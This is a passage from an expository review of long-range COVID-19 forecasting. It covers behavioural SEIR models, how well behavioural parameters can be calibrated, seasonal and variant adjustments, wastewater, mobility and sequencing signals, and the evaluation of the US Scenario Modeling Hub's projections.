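where β₀ is the transmission rate without any caution, w is a weather factor, f′ is the perceived risk of death, and α and g determine how strongly people react. Perceived risk follows the actual daily death rate f with a delay:

df′/dt = (f − f′)/τ

The delay τ has one value when deaths are above the perceived level and another when they are below it, because people may become alarmed faster than they relax. The calibration allowed 1 to 100 days for the first value and 10 to 400 days for the second.

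Suppose g is 1 and β halves when perceived deaths reach two per million people per day. If R₀ is 3 and nearly everyone is susceptible, R(t) reaches 1 when β has fallen to a third of its initial value, which happens at four deaths per million per day. The epidemic grows when perceived deaths are below that level and shrinks when they are above it. Once half the population is immune, the level drops to one death per million per day. If nearly everyone is still susceptible, a variant that is 50% more transmissible raises the level from four to seven.

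Deaths may settle at that level or swing around it, depending on how long people take to react to changes in the number of infectious people. With the London latent and infectious periods, the swings die out if the delay is shorter than about 13 days. With a longer delay they grow into repeated waves, which are about two months apart when the delay is close to 13 days. Waves are the more likely result, because deaths come roughly two weeks after people are infectious and public perception lags further.

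Rahmandad and colleagues use this feedback to explain why a persistence forecast is so hard to beat. Caution and relaxation keep pushing R(t) back towards 1, so deaths tend to stay roughly constant, as the forecast predicts.

### Twenty weeks ahead

Rahmandad and colleagues tested SEIRb on 46 weekly forecast dates from May 2020 to March 2021 in 53 US states and territories. For each date and place, they calibrated the model to the deaths and cases reported by then and forecast weekly deaths 1 to 20 weeks ahead, which gave 46,116 forecasts to compare with the outcomes. SEIRb was more accurate than the median of the models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Among individual models, it ranked in the top ten at short lead times and second beyond five weeks.

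They then removed one feature at a time. Without the behavioural response, the model did worse than the hub median and most of the hub's individual models. Weather helped most at long lead times. State resetting, which adjusts the sizes of the exposed and infectious groups on the forecast date to match recent deaths, helped only up to about eight weeks ahead. For example, if ten people die each day, 0.5% of infections are fatal and people stay infectious for ten days, the infectious group should be reset to about 20,000 people, whatever its previous size in the simulation.

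The comparison with the version without behaviour is weaker evidence for the feedback than it looks, because that version's β changes only with the weather, so it cannot follow several waves. A stronger baseline would hold β at its latest estimate, as a large majority of the hub's compartmental models did according to the study's supplement, *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*. SEIRb's rank among those models is therefore better evidence. So is the performance of the hub model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which switched on distancing when projected deaths passed eight per million per day and was one of the best models at long range.

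SEIRb also benefited somewhat from hindsight, as Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge. They built it after the events, knowing that the epidemic had come in waves. For each date, the calibration's starting points also included the parameter values already fitted for the following week. This does not use later data directly, but if many values fit about equally well, it can steer the search towards those that later data support.

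Epidemic forecasts are usually limited to one or two weeks. According to *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA*, the assumption that conditions stay constant is roughly valid for a week ahead but not for four weeks or more. SEIRb's 20-week forecast contradicts the usual limit less than it seems to, partly because it predicted deaths, which are easier to forecast than cases, and partly because Rahmandad and colleagues judged it against other forecasts, so it could be more accurate than the others and still be far from the truth.

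The supplement's regressions for the hub models, which do not include SEIRb, illustrate the difference. The table compares each type's typical error in forecasting deaths with that of a persistence forecast.

| Weeks ahead | Compartmental, with state resetting | Compartmental, without | Curve fitting and machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6% | +25% | +15% |
| 4 | −16% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | −22% | −2% | +3% |
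| 14 | −14% | +8% | +16% |

The persistence forecast's error was about 3.5 times as large at 14 weeks as at one week. The best type of model kept its skill relative to that forecast for more than three months, even though its typical error roughly tripled.

The period also suited a behavioural model because restrictions, caution and the seasons drove most of the changes in US transmission from May 2020 to March 2021. Rahmandad and colleagues stopped there because vaccination and the Delta variant changed the epidemic soon afterwards, and they say SEIRb may need more detail to handle them. The feedback can represent people's reaction to a variant once deaths rise, but it cannot predict when the variant will arrive.

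All the hub models did worse when a peak or trough fell between the forecast date and the target date. SEIRb stayed near the top at long lead times whether or not there was a turn. There is no strong support in the supplement for a special advantage of behavioural models after a turn, even though behavioural feedback should help most at turning points because it makes waves turn.

### Can data reveal how people will react?

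A behavioural model replaces the question of what β will be with the question of how strongly people react, and the data may not answer that either. In the New York City study, Barboza and colleagues made the reduction in contacts depend on the share p of the population that is infected:

reduction = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(p − c)))

Contacts halve when p reaches c, and k determines how abrupt the response is. The behavioural model had a root mean square error of 1,038 cases a week, 23% lower than the 1,356 for the same model without behaviour, restarted in each wave. The weighted interval score hardly changed (653 against 644), although the behavioural model had 12 parameters instead of five. Both scores measure the fit to past data, so they do not show that the behavioural model would forecast better.

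Calibration barely reduced the uncertainty in k and c. The median for c was about 0.1% in the first two waves and 0.7% in the third, with wide intervals. If c is 0.7% rather than 0.1%, infections can climb about seven times as high before contacts halve. This uncertainty, together with the trade-off between β and the response described earlier, leaves a forecaster unsure how high the next wave will go.

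Hong and colleagues found a related problem in simulations of their behavioural SEIR model. Its transmission rate is β₀(t)(1 − x), where x is the share of people who comply with distancing. That share grows or shrinks according to the payoffs of complying, which depend on how common the infection is. Some payoffs produce a single wave, and others produce successive waves that shrink or at first grow. When the true payoffs were near the boundary between two of these patterns, the model could miss later peaks after being calibrated to 60 days of artificial data, even though its estimates were close to the truth.

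In simulations in *Data-informed parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models*, calibrating a model early in a pandemic, when forecasts matter most, gave biased estimates of the behavioural parameters. People's behaviour can also change in ways the model doesn't capture. *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling* reports that people's sensitivity to epidemic indicators varied with cumulative deaths, vaccination coverage and signs of pandemic fatigue. A change in that sensitivity is itself a structural break, because the model keeps using the old response.

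Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Paradox of Neglecting Changes in Behavior*, fitted four models to the first COVID-19 wave in 30 US locations, one with constant transmission and three in which deaths reduce transmission. They conclude that standard models, which ignore changes in behaviour, misestimate both transmissibility and the final size of the epidemic.

### Planning for winter and unknown variants

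Yang and Shaman, whose seasonal term appeared earlier, combined it with two other changes to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths up to 26 weeks ahead in ten US states. The first limits the spread of the Kalman filter's ensemble of model copies. Some copies predict a large early outbreak, which uses up their susceptible people and wrongly rules out a later wave. At each time step of the forecast, Yang and Shaman therefore pulled every copy towards the average:

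new value = average + 0.9 × (old value − average)

They applied this "deflation" to the numbers of susceptible, exposed and infectious people but not to the parameters.

The second change accounts for new variants without specifying which will emerge. Yang and Shaman reasoned that a new variant is more likely to spread after a large local wave or during waves across much of the world, so they slightly raised susceptibility and transmissibility at those times. They kept the increases small because variants that change transmission dramatically are rare and hard to predict.

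The table shows how often the central forecast was within 25% of the reported weekly number, first without any of the three changes (the baseline) and then with all three. The forecasts started between July 2020 and September 2022.

| Weeks ahead | Cases, baseline | Cases, all changes | Deaths, baseline | Deaths, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 26% | 38% | 39% | 48% |
| 9–16 | 4% | 20% | 7% | 25% |
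| 17–26 | 1% | 16% | 1% | 16% |

The improvement is large, but with all three changes, about four out of five case forecasts made nine or more weeks ahead still missed by more than 25%. The baseline is also weak. It did about as well as ARIMA models, but Yang and Shaman did not compare either with a persistence forecast. The rule for variants improved case forecasts in the Alpha, Delta and Omicron waves and made almost no difference in the winter of 2020–21, before these variants spread widely. Yang and Shaman wrote the rule after seeing all these waves, so its success on them is weaker evidence than success on a later variant would be.

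These tests also used information that no forecaster would have had. To isolate the three changes, Yang and Shaman gave the model the mobility, vaccination, detection and fatality figures for the forecast period. They expect real-time accuracy to be lower. They chose the strongest deflation and the best form of seasonality by comparing results on the same forecasts.

Their real-time test is therefore more informative, although it covers only one winter. In early October 2022 they forecast cases and deaths to the end of March 2023. The weekly case forecasts generally followed reported cases in all ten states, but the death forecasts were too low in five. The 50% intervals for total cases contained the reported total in every state. Well-calibrated intervals would miss the total in about half the states, so these were probably too wide, though errors in one winter are likely to be similar across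 states. For Massachusetts, the 50% interval for the share of people infected over the six months was 15% to 47%.

Deflation also has a drawback because it limits the ensemble's spread, while a drifting growth rate makes the true uncertainty grow quickly with lead time. Yang and Shaman found that the ensemble could become so narrow that it gave no probability to the week when the peak actually came, so they did not test stronger deflation. The method suits regular winters and gradual changes in immunity. To allow for another change like Omicron, it would have to widen the intervals it was meant to narrow.

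Accurate long-range forecasts were also easier to make once the pandemic had settled down. Bowie and Friston report that their earlier projections of UK deaths were too low by a factor of two, but that their projections for November 2023 to October 2024 were accurate to within 20%.

### Wastewater, mobility and sequencing

Infected people shed virus into sewers before many of them feel ill or see a doctor, so a rise in infections can appear in wastewater before it appears in hospitals. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (Alhassan, Karami and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 189 US treatment plants in 2023–24 in which viral concentrations rose 2 to 12 days before hospital admissions. It also cites a study in Idaho that combined wastewater data with an SEIR model and forecast outbreaks up to 11 days ahead.

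A week's lead is valuable after a structural break. In the earlier example with 20% noise, a 28-day forecast was off by a factor of 2.9 when the growth rate was fitted to seven days of data after the break, and by a factor of 1.4 when it was fitted to 14 days. If wastewater data were as precise as admissions data, a seven-day lead would reduce the error from a factor of 2.9 to 1.4. But the CDC publishes wastewater data only once a week, so the newest sample can be several days old when forecasters see it, which would erase a two-day lead.

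Alhassan and colleagues tested 11 statistical models, each on 133 weekly forecasts of the wastewater signal from March 2022 to September 2024. ARIMA and a flexible regression method were generally best one to two weeks ahead, and combinations of sub-epidemic models were best three to four weeks ahead. The study did not forecast hospital admissions, so it does not show how much wastewater data improves those forecasts. It also used data as released in October 2024, which included revisions made after the forecast dates. Lopez and colleagues had found mixed results when forecasters used wastewater to predict cases.

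Mobility data from phones show a change in contacts before the resulting infections appear in wastewater. A forecaster can therefore allow for the change during the ten days or so before it affects hospital admissions. Beyond that, the forecast depends on how people will move in future. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), a version of the model that used mobility data had to keep the forecast week's contact pattern for all later weeks. The alternative was to use a language model to generate future contacts from the projected number of admissions.

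Mobility data also miss changes such as wearing masks or meeting outdoors. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) argues that people respond to risk in ways other than changing where they go, and models that response without mobility data. In *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025) compared one behavioural model that used mobility data with two that calculated people's response from the epidemic itself. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Epidemic modelling and the challenge of accounting for human behaviour*, the two models without mobility data often forecast the first COVID-19 wave in nine regions as well as the other model or better. That wave was a favourable test for them because the danger was new and people reacted strongly.

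Neither mobility nor wastewater levels can explain why transmission has changed when a new variant is responsible. Genetic sequencing of samples can, and it can give the longest warning of the three. Suppose an old variant's infections shrink by 3% a day while a new one's grow by 5%. If q is the new variant's share of infections, the total grows at

r = (1 − q) × (−0.03) + q × 0.05

The total therefore keeps falling until q reaches 37.5%. The share itself follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which Porebski and colleagues also used for variants in their projections:

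q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here k is the difference between the two growth rates, 0.08 per day, and t₀ is the date when the share reaches half. The share takes 51 days to rise from 1% to 37.5%, and 30 days from 5%. A forecaster who saw the new variant at 5% would have a month's warning of an upturn not yet visible in case counts, as in Germany before the Alpha wave. If sequencing results take two weeks, about 16 days of warning remain.

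Sequencing gives less warning when a variant spreads quickly. If the variant's growth advantage is 0.25 per day instead of 0.08, total infections start to rise when its share reaches 12%, less than four days after it passes 5%. Useful warning then has to come from another country. Sequencing also cannot help with a variant that does not exist yet. Yang and Shaman consider sequencing useful for a few weeks ahead, after which competition between variants can develop unexpectedly.

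### Stating the change instead of predicting it

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked teams what would happen under stated conditions. In most rounds, its organisers and public health officials chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a new variant, and combined a high and a low value of each to make four scenarios. Between four and nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead under each scenario. Howerton and colleagues evaluated 14 rounds published from February 2021 to November 2022.

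Each team decides how to turn a scenario into equations. Porebski and colleagues used the logistic curve to set the variant's future share and specified how much it escapes existing immunity. They also adjusted the hospital and death rates for its severity. In one pessimistic scenario for Omicron, they multiplied both rates by 0.7.

The hub treated the teams' models as competing hypotheses and averaged their probabilities, so the combined interval reflects the disagreement between models. It also left out the highest and lowest values. The combined 95% intervals contained about 79% of the outcomes, nearly twice the share for a typical single model. The table compares the combined projection's weighted interval score with two alternatives.

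| Quantity | Against a flat forecast | Against the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 46% better | 48% worse |
| Hospital admissions | 39% better | 41% worse |
| Deaths | 58% better | 104% worse |

The second comparison is unequal, because a four-week-ahead forecast uses much newer data than a projection made months earlier. It still suggests that planners should use a recent forecast instead of an old projection for the coming month. The scenario projections had an advantage too, because Howerton and colleagues scored them only where the scenarios had stayed close to reality, whereas forecasters could not submit several versions and have the best one chosen afterwards.

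If the models had been well calibrated, the scenarios chosen as most realistic would have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues conclude that the hub's projections were sometimes accurate for the wrong reasons.

The projections were also poor at predicting growth. They predicted a rise in only 24% of the periods in which cases, admissions or deaths rose, and a fall in another 23%. Overall, they got the direction right 43% of the time, compared with 34% for continuing the current trend.

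Scenario projections did poorly on Delta and well on Omicron, the two best-documented variant waves. The Delta scenarios included the right range of transmissibility, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was because vaccine protection waned faster than expected, Delta differed from earlier variants in ways besides transmissibility, and people became less cautious during the quiet early summer. For Omicron, data from South Africa had already given a good idea of the variant's properties, and people's behaviour was fairly stable. The projections followed that wave well for three months and scored better than the four-week-ahead forecasts for cases and admissions.

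Scenarios can therefore cover a change in transmission that someone has already thought of, and they work best when the other drivers of transmission stay steady. The hub took an average of five weeks to publish projections after finalizing a set of scenarios, and it cancelled one round because Omicron appeared in the meantime. In each of the last four rounds, which came after the first Omicron wave, one of the two factors was the emergence of variants that escape immunity. The first of these rounds did poorly on every measure, and its models disagreed widely about the effect of waning immunity. Projections from the other three anticipated further waves and their rough size, but were less accurate about their timing. A round in June 2023 projected two years ahead under six scenarios, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*.

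Officials also used the projections to compare policies. Two rounds informed the US decision in September 2022 to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. When comparing policies, the difference between the scenarios with and without boosters matters more than the accuracy of either one. The estimated difference may be accurate even if both projections are too high, provided their errors are similar. Nobody can check this difference directly, because only one of the two policies takes place.
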